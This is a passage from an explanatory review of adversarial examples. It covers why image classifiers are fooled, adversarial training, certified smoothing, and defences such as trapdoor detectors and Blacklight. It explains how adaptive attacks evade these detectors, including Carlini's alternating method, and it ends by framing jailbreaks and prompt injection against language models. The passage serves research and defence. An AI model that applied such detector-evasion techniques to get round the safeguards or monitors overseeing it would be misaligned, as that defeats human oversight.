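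A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every image. If the set is an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance to it from a random image is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072 and radii chosen to match the network, the result falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

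Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension that lay further from random images. But some of this correlation may come from the sampling method. If small changes are enough to make a network confident, the search stops while the sample is still mostly noise, and noise varies in every direction. Fragility could therefore cause the high measured dimension rather than result from it.

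### Too little data or computation

Perhaps robust classifiers exist but are harder to learn. In a theoretical model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with √d, where d is the number of pixels.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each equal to +1 in class A and −1 in class B, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with a single picture of class A can use that picture's pixel values as weights. On a new picture of class A, the signal adds about 10,000 to the score and the noise typically shifts it by about 2,600 either way, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the weights are mostly noise from the first picture. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can choose the direction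 of each change based on the sign of its weight and shift the score by about 20,000, more than enough to reverse the answer. If the learner averages 100 pictures, the noise in the weights falls to a tenth, and the attacker can shift the score by only about 5,000.

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues suggested that models might be easy to mislead because robust classifiers are hard to find. In the problems they constructed, a robust classifier exists, but finding it takes an infeasible amount of computing. An accurate classifier is easy to find because every input carries a faint signal that encodes its label, but an attacker can overwrite that signal. This proves that such problems can exist, but not that recognising photographs is one of them.

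A shortage of training data does not easily explain why real adversarial perturbations often transfer from one model to another. In the example above, a perturbation aligned with the noise in one training picture would hardly affect a classifier built from another picture.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues start from the fact that training rewards anything that predicts the label. Photographs may contain faint patterns that are reliable on new pictures but that people never notice, and an ordinary classifier has no reason to ignore them. Formally, let f be any function that computes a number from a picture, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The pattern that f measures is useful if

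E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is *robustly* useful if this still holds after an attacker has changed every picture to do the most damage:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A pattern that passes only the first test is useful but non-robust. An attacker can mislead a classifier that relies on such patterns by reversing them, without changing anything a person would use to classify the input.

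Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns.

1. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They gave every training picture a target class. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat got the target "deer".
3. They used PGD to perturb each picture until the classifier assigned it to its target, within an L2 budget of 0.5, and then relabelled the picture with the target. To a person, the result was an unaltered cat with the label "deer".
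4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, with nine broad groups of animals and a budget of 3. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
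| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is more striking because every training picture was labeled as something other than what it visibly showed. A classifier that had learned what cats look like would call them deer. To score 43.7%, the new classifier must have learned what deer have in common from faint changes to pictures of cats.

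As a control, the team made the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier, one trained on attacked pictures with their correct labels. A new classifier trained on the next-class version of this set scored only 5.8% on the correct test labels, but 65.5% when those labels were also shifted by one class, because it had learned the visible objects under the wrong labels.

### Objections to the experiment

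In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation towards "deer" may also slightly strengthen features that people use to recognise a deer. When the targets are random, the rest of the picture is unrelated to the new label, so a model can learn from these faint cues. A linear model restricted to provably robust patterns reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target set, so part of that result comes from ordinary visible cues. On the next-class set it reached only 6.81%, below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the next-class set because of this possible leakage.

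Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Another network learned to read handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy from pictures of clothes that a digit classifier had labelled. Wallace concluded that a classifier's mistakes pass on what it has learned, and that the Ilyas experiment is a special case. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something passes from the old model to the new one, but said that this is their own hypothesis, since the new model could do well on ordinary pictures only if what it received was useful there.

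A further comment, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), limits the claim more seriously. Nakkiran built perturbations that mislead one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still give the right answer. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on their target but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with them, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the correct labels. So some adversarial examples contain nothing useful.

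Nakkiran also described a task with no fragile patterns, in which a model must tell all-black images from all-white ones when both have slight pixel noise. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when 10% of the training labels were wrong and a network was trained until it memorised them, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

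Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant only that removing faults such as overfitting will not remove the adversarial examples that come from useful patterns, not that every adversarial example comes from them. Their claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests, but the evidence supports it. They also argued that classifiers trained on the next-class set follow the hidden patterns more than the visible ones, because theirs scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. This seems to depend on the attack, since Nakkiran's rerun with PGD under an L-infinity budget gave 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones.

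The definition of non-robust features is loose. Nakkiran considers it empty because every dataset has features that meet it, and Engstrom and colleagues concede that it includes some odd mixtures of robust and useless patterns. The hidden patterns can also be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose.

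### Many concepts in few dimensions

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store information. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. If it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and activating one concept slightly activates others. Researchers call this packing superposition. If aᵢ is the activation of concept i and vᵢ its direction, a later layer that looks for concept j reads

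aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

Interference is the sum of what other active concepts add to a concept's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary pictures because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If concept j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of those by 0.1 raises the reading for j by 0.5, even though the attacker has not changed j directly.

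Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 quantities into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks that packed more quantities into those units, which is called superposition, were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a full-sized image network, so there they tested only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, and estimated superposition indirectly.

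In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used interference to predict attacks. In small networks, the perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly in the direction their formula predicted, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

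The match is weaker in image classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues made a model represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes in only two dimensions, interference between classes predicted the side effects of an attack with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

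The explanations based on superposition and predictive patterns can both be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that small networks drop some concepts under adversarial training. The dropped concepts are the ones Ilyas and colleagues would call non-robust, and on average they cause more interference than the concepts the networks keep.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

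If fragile patterns help a classifier, its accuracy should fall when it stops using them. Suppose a visible pattern gives the right label 90% of the time, and a faint one that an attacker can always reverse gives it 98% of the time. A classifier that uses the faint pattern scores 98% on clean pictures and 0% under attack, while one that uses the visible pattern scores 90% on both. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a model of this kind to argue that there is a trade-off between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained fit that argument. Adversarial training lowered their accuracy on clean pictures from 95.25% to 90.83% and raised their accuracy under attack, at a perturbation budget of 0.5, from zero to 70.90%.

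The trade-off exists only when the faint pattern is more accurate than any robust one. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training misses it because a fragile pattern is predictive too. Nakkiran's example with black and white images is similar. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced ordinary errors from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an average error of 0.78% with adversarial training and an error of 1.14% without it.

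These examples show that the loss is not inherent to classification, but digits are an easy case, and the examples do not show how to avoid it on photographs. Gorton and Lewis instead suggest that, if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network has to represent fewer concepts than a network of its size otherwise could. A larger network might make up for this.

### Comparisons with human vision

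Human vision is the main reason to think that accuracy and robustness can go together, but people are less robust when they are rushed. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that misled a group of image networks, showed people the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, and asked them to choose between two labels. The perturbations made people choose wrongly more often. Turning the perturbation upside down before adding it weakened the effect, so reduced picture quality could not fully explain the errors. The changes were larger than most attacks on networks need, and people with time to look generally still recognise the object. People may make more errors at a glimpse because the brain has no time to check its first impression, which would make its processing more like a network's single pass from pixels to label.

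When Salvatore and colleagues compared what networks and people recognise, almost all the images their search produced looked like noise to a person, even when the network confidently classified them as a cat or a truck. Images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, matched to a string of random letters were as easy to find as images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom". The search produced a few recognisable animals only with the most robust networks, and only for the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions.

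The claim that human concepts have about 20 dimensions is less secure, because it is based on measurements of photographs, not human judgements. A person will still call a photograph a cat after almost any faint noise is added to it, so the set of images that people would call cats also extends in every direction.

### How the predictions have fared

The linearity and high-dimensional geometry explanations both imply that inputs with more dimensions should be easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested image datasets of different dimensions and found this effect. The result supports both explanations but does not distinguish between them.

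Changing only the training data is a better test, because the network's design and the number of pixels stay the same. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, altered an unrelated picture until its features in that network matched those of the original. They meant to keep the patterns that the robust network used and scramble the rest. Ordinary training on the new pictures gave 85.40% accuracy on clean test pictures and 48.20% under attack at a budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave only 4.49% under attack. Neither linearity nor the number of dimensions can account for that difference. However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds that such datasets still contain non-robust features.

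Transferability also helps distinguish the explanations. If attacks exploit predictive patterns in the data, they should transfer best to networks that readily learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set and found that the designs that learned most from it were also misled most often by transferred attacks. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they do not transfer and networks do not learn useful patterns from them. Superposition offers another reason why networks share a weakness. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, 5% of attacks transferred when the input quantities were independent, compared with 98% when strong correlations among them forced every network to arrange its concepts in the same way.

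The two kinds of adversarial example also respond differently to defences. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that adversarially trained models resist attacks that do not use predictive patterns, but fail once the attacker's budget is large enough to change the patterns themselves. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks parameters whose loss stays low under small shifts, protects specifically against attacks that do not use predictive patterns.

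## Defences, and how robustness is tested

A defence against evasion attacks is hard to test, since it may seem to work only because the attack was weak. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, giving it a "clean" accuracy of 90%. An attack program then finds adversarial examples for 350 of those 900 within a fixed perturbation budget. The measured robust accuracy is 55%, but the true figure may be lower, since a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 550 pictures. If someone proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's correct answer on 400 of the pictures, the certified accuracy is 40%, and the true robust accuracy must lie between 40% and 55%.

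These figures do not measure how well a model handles natural changes in its data, such as fog, blur or a new camera. No attacker chooses these changes, so researchers measure average accuracy under them, whereas robust accuracy is measured under the worst change within the budget. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. The digit network of Szegedy and colleagues tolerated random noise but failed under a much fainter perturbation. A model that withstands every small perturbation may still fail in fog, which changes pixels by far more than the budget allows.

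### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far is to attack the model during its own training. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

E is again the average over the data. The inner problem is the one an attacker solves in any evasion attack, and the trainer's outer problem is to find parameters that keep even the worst loss low. If the loss were low for every allowed δ on every picture, no attack within the budget could succeed.

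The training program alternates between the two problems.

1. It takes a batch of labelled pictures and holds θ fixed.
2. It runs PGD on each picture. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, within an L-infinity budget of 8 levels out of 255.
3. It holds the perturbed pictures fixed, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to θ, and updates θ in the usual way.
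4. It moves on to the next batch and computes new perturbations, because the old ones were aimed at parameters that have since changed.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and δ is the worst case. Neither condition holds exactly, because the networks contain non-smooth units and PGD only approximates the maximum. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

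The method makes training take roughly eight times as long, because seven attack steps and one update require eight gradient computations per batch instead of one. The network also has to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks to recognise digits against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

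Using the fast gradient sign method in step 2, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, takes less computation but fails at large perturbation budgets. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network learns to recognise them but remains vulnerable to PGD.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. A wide network reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Attacks computed without access to the network were less effective. Perturbations computed on a separate adversarially trained copy left its accuracy at 64.2%, and those computed on an ordinarily trained copy left it at 86.0%, close to its accuracy on clean pictures.

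The protection is specific to the size of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker's changes went slightly above that limit.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a picture has no adversarial examples. For small networks, exact methods can determine whether it has any, but as of 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) instead certifies a different classifier built on top of the network.

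Their smoothed classifier g adds random noise z to the picture many times, asks the network f to label every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + z) = c )

Each entry of z comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Then no perturbation whose L2 size is below

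R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can change the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share p of the bell curve lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.023) is −2.

For example, σ might be 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the model might label 97,900 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". A standard statistical bound then gives 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.977, which leaves at most 0.023 for any other label. The formula gives R = 0.125 × (2 + 2) = 0.5.

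The reason is that a perturbation δ only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. For a given p₁, the worst possible network has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that network, the probability of "cat" after the move is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With the numbers above, a perturbation of size 0.25 can lower the probability of "cat" from 97.7% to 84%, and one of size 0.5 can lower it to 50%, where "cat" stops being the majority answer. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

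On ImageNet, they certified that a classifier with 67% clean accuracy would label 49% of test pictures correctly under any perturbation of L2 size up to 0.5. Adding more noise extends the certified radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was 12% and clean accuracy was 44%.

A radius of 0.5 is small. It covers a change of about 4 brightness levels to each of 1,000 values in the picture. An ImageNet picture typically enters a network as 150,528 values, and changing every one by 4 levels produces an L2 distance of about 6. The certificate does not cover that attack, although 4 levels is a standard L-infinity limit for ImageNet.

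Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few copies the program gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker could try to force this outcome. The number of copies also limits R. Even if all 100,000 agree, the next one might not, so at σ = 0.25 the program can certify a radius of only about 0.95.

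### How other defences failed

Many researchers looked for something cheaper than adversarial training. Most of their defences failed once somebody designed an attack for them.

One large group of defences made the model's gradients useless to the attacker, sometimes unintentionally. For example, a defence might round each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image. The network behind the rounding is still as easy to mislead as before. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated by using raw scores, had a similar fault.

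Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked defences of this kind. One of their techniques is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the picture through the real model, including the rounding. When it works backwards to compute the gradient, it replaces the rounding with a smooth function that gives nearly the same output, such as one that leaves each pixel unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

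Another group of defences leaves the model unchanged and adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The attacker must then mislead both the classifier and the detector with the same perturbation. Carlini and Wagner showed that this was possible in 2017, when they bypassed ten detection methods.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes successful attacks on an ensemble of detectors and on feature squeezing, which smooths a picture in several ways and checks whether the model's answer changes. These combinations were not significantly harder to beat than their parts. If every detector looks for signs that the attacker can compute, the attacker can add all of those signs to the attack's loss function.

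By 2020 researchers knew that they had to test defences with adaptive attacks, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The developers of all thirteen had attempted adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

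These counts show that acceptance at a good conference is weak evidence that a defence works, even when the paper includes an adaptive test. They do not give the failure rate of all published defences, because people who try to break defences choose which ones to attack.

### Rules for a sound test

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker must start the test again. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to the test set in ordinary machine learning, which is informative only if nobody has tuned the model to it.

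A tester should also combine attacks picture by picture, counting a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If one attack defeats a model on 30 of 100 pictures and a second defeats it on 30 others, each alone leaves an accuracy of 70%. A real attacker can try both, so the correct figure is 40%. Averaging the two results, or reporting only the stronger attack, would still give 70%.

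Some test results show that the attack is faulty. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack works better, the white-box attack is probably following bad gradients. The CIFAR-10 results from Mądry and colleagues pass this check, since direct attacks reduced the network's accuracy more than transferred ones. Another check is to give the attacker a very large perturbation budget. An attacker who may turn every picture grey must be able to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

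The attack also needs enough computation, and testers often cut back on it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 attack steps instead of 100 and tested on a quarter of the pictures. Its accuracy figures were about 0.5% higher than the public ones for the same models. This error is small, but some papers claim improvements of about the same size.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, runs the same attack on every model so that their scores are comparable. The attack, AutoAttack, combines four methods, needs no tuning by the user, and exposes many weak defences. But because it is fixed in advance, it cannot be tailored to a new kind of defence, so a good AutoAttack score is necessary but not sufficient to show that such a defence is robust.

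### Trapdoors

Shan's own defensive work includes one of the best-documented cases of a defence facing an adaptive attack. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) reasoned that it may be impossible to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, so they planted weaknesses that attackers would find first and watched for anyone using them.

1. For each label, the owner chooses a faint pattern called a trapdoor. In the version that protects every label, it consists of five small squares of random noise scattered over the picture and blended in at 10% strength.
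2. The owner trains the model on ordinary pictures and on pictures that contain a trapdoor, labelled with the trapdoor's target. The model learns to give that label whenever the pattern is present. This is a backdoor, planted by the owner instead of an enemy.
3. The owner records the trapdoor's signature Sₜ, the average of the features that the model computes for pictures containing the trapdoor for label t.
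4. When the deployed model gives an input x the label t, a detector compares the input's features h(x) with Sₜ, and rejects the input if cos(h(x), Sₜ) > φₜ.

The cosine measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The owner sets the threshold φₜ by choosing how many mistaken rejections of clean pictures to tolerate. An attack that follows gradients towards label t tends to go through the trapdoor, because it is the easiest route to the label.

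Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the model and all its parameters, but not the training data or the detector. They tested six standard attacks on four tasks: recognising digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 images and faces. With all labels protected and the detector set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, it caught at least 94% of adversarial examples in every test. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point. The team proved that following a trapdoor gives a successful attack, but acknowledged that they had not proved that every attack must follow one.

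The team also tried adaptive attacks on its own defence. In one, the attacker knows the trapdoor exactly, trains a copy of the model to forget it, and computes adversarial examples on that copy. The detector missed most of these examples, but they misled the protected model at most 6.7% of the time. Examples computed on the original model, before the team added trapdoors, succeeded at most 3% of the time. Adding trapdoors had changed the model so much that attacks rarely transferred.

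After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence, and Shan and Zhao supplied the code. Carlini (2020) reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* that the work took two and a half hours from when he first read the code.

Carlini first tried the obvious method, maximising the classification loss minus a multiple of the similarity to the signature. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shan's team had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

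The weakness of the formula is that it can spend the whole budget on one goal and miss the other. Carlini therefore switched between the goals. While the model misclassifies the picture, the program lowers only the similarity. While the model is still right, the program raises only the classification loss, in the direction

a − [(a · b)/(b · b)] b

where a is the gradient of that loss and b is the gradient of the similarity. Subtracting the part of a that lies along b gives a step that, if small, barely affects the detector. The AUC fell to 0.02. With the threshold set to reject 10% of clean pictures, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

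Keeping the signature secret did not help either, because an attacker can estimate it by running an ordinary attack on many pictures, letting the results fall into the trapdoor, and averaging their features.

Shan and colleagues reported Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and amended the defence so that the detector compares only a changing random selection of the features. On handwritten digits, using 5% of the features cut the success of the attack with a known signature from nearly 90% to 40%. They called this preliminary. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues developed Carlini's alternating method further and used it on a CIFAR-10 model with the random selection in place. At a budget of 0.01, and with the detector rejecting 5% of clean pictures, the attack succeeded 100%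 of the time, compared with the 2% that Shan's team had reported. Shan's team confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues assumed an attacker who can use the detector. Shan's basic threat model had ruled this out, but Carlini had already shown how to estimate the detector's secret part. Bryniarski's method also defeated three other published detectors, and each attack took minutes or hours on one graphics processor.

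Carlini complains that researchers learn little from cases like this. They learn something about adversarial examples when breaking a defence takes a new idea, but if gradient descent with a well-chosen loss is enough, they learn only that one defence does not work.

### Blacklight and query attacks

Defending a model is easier if the attacker can only send it queries, because the operator sees every one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) argued that defenders should therefore record past queries, since defences that judge each input separately had done badly.

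*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made the idea fast enough for large services. It is based on the assumption that anyone searching for a small perturbation must submit pictures that closely resemble one another, which ordinary users rarely do. It computes a fingerprint for each query.

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that many small differences disappear.
2. It reads the values through a sliding window, 20 at a time for CIFAR-10, and turns the contents of each window into a short code with a secret one-way function. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 codes, and changing a single value affects at most 20 of them.
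3. It keeps 50 of the codes and compares them with those of earlier queries. If more than 25 match any one earlier query, it rejects the new query.

Blacklight rejects the query instead of relying on account bans, because an attacker in its threat model can control many accounts and send millions of queries. Comparing a query with 100,000 earlier fingerprints takes a few milliseconds.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks against models that classify digits, road signs, and images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished, usually after two to seven queries, and after 19 to 48 for the slow Boundary attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary queries triggered it, although a service with ten million queries a day could still reject thousands by mistake. The earlier stateful defence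 flagged under 2% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, and persistent attackers beat it 78% to 100% of the time.

Li and colleagues also considered hypothetical attackers who could learn the exact gradient from each query and would therefore need very few queries. Blacklight caught all of those using a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and 81% of those using a version of PGD. Blacklight has little to compare when an attacker trains a substitute model elsewhere and submits only the finished image, so the team suggests combining it with a defence against transferred attacks.

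Later research, including *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), was less favourable to this family of defences. The similarity test is an obvious target for an adaptive attacker, who only needs queries that produce different fingerprints but are still useful to the search.

### After a leak or a poisoning

Blacklight does not help once somebody steals the model, because the thief can run white-box attacks on the copy without sending any queries. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. The owner still has the training data and can train a replacement, but adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on the same data, so the replacement must resist attacks computed on the leaked version. The trapdoor experiments had already produced pairs of models with little transfer of attacks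 between them, but they do not show whether a replacement would resist a thief who knows how the owner made it.

Shan also worked on investigating poisoning attacks after they happen. *Poison Forensics* starts from an incident, such as a misclassified input, and traces it back to the training items responsible. Removing every possible group of items in turn, and retraining the model each time to see whether the error disappears, would take far too long. Tracing does not prevent the first incident, but it can help a defender remove the poison and perhaps identify who supplied it. *UTrace* (2024) applies poisoning forensics to private collaborative learning, where several parties train a model together without showing one another their data. The search is harder in this setting because the investigator cannot look through the training set.

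A company could in principle use the kind of tracing in this part of Shan's work to find pictures that artists have cloaked.

### Current scores and their cost

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences, and it dominates the RobustBench leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers, something papers on robustness rarely do. The table gives the most robust model in each category, its accuracy under AutoAttack, and the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

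| Test and budget | Robust model, clean pictures | Robust model, attacked pictures | Best ordinary model, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the robust model misclassifies nearly 13 times as many clean pictures as the best ordinary one, and a white-box attacker still succeeds on about a quarter of all pictures. All four leading models use MeanSparse, which adjusts a network's features after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. That network has the same architecture as the leading MeanSparse model, and the newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024.

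The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary models often have different designs and sometimes more training data. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. These figures are also rough. About half the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a result for the exact one, and Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from earlier papers without retraining the models. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points.

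Scores are much higher than in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at the same L-infinity budget and under a weaker test. Larger networks probably explain part of the rise. The leading CIFAR-10 network has 94 layers and 16 times the standard width. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 entries also use extra training data.

The leaderboard cannot show how much each of these contributed, because developers changed network size, data and training method together. The ImageNet results partly isolate the effect of data, since 29 of the 30 robust models use no additional data by Bunzel's count. Their average clean accuracy still rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, so better architectures and training can recover much of the lost accuracy without additional data.

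Robust models lose far more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that data also matters. The two datasets have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many per class. This fits Schmidt's argument that robust classifiers need more training examples than ones that are only accurate. However, 100 classes are also harder to tell apart than 10, and a small perturbation can push an image into more wrong classes.

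## Misleading language models and agents

The attacks described so far add a small δ to a picture and succeed when the model's label is no longer y. Both the small change and the test for success are hard to apply to a language model, whose input and output are text. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. An attacker can change a pixel by 0.02 but can only replace a token with a different one. Swapping one word may preserve the meaning ("large" for "big") or reverse it ("now" for "not"). A limit on the number of changed words therefore doesn't ensure that the correct answer stays the same, as the pixel budget was meant to do.

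There is usually no single correct answer either, since a model can answer a harmless question, or refuse a harmful one, in thousands of acceptable ways. Instead of comparing the output with y, researchers therefore have a judge, either a person or another model, decide whether the reply was acceptable. People can disagree with the judge, as in a dispute SecurityWeek reports over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. A researcher presented outputs as evidence of bypassed safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of them did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has an interest in that verdict, but no measurement of distance could settle the question. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that a newer Claude model scored worse on some harmlessness tests, and suspects that the model is often right where the scoring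 rubric marks it wrong.

What survives is the broader definition that Gilmer and colleagues preferred, an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The attack still counts as evasion, because the model's parameters stay fixed. Its reply r can be written as

r = f(s, u, d)

where s is the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), u is the user's request, and d is any outside text that the model reads while carrying out the request. The threat model no longer limits ‖δ‖. It states which of s, u and d the attacker can write.

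### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

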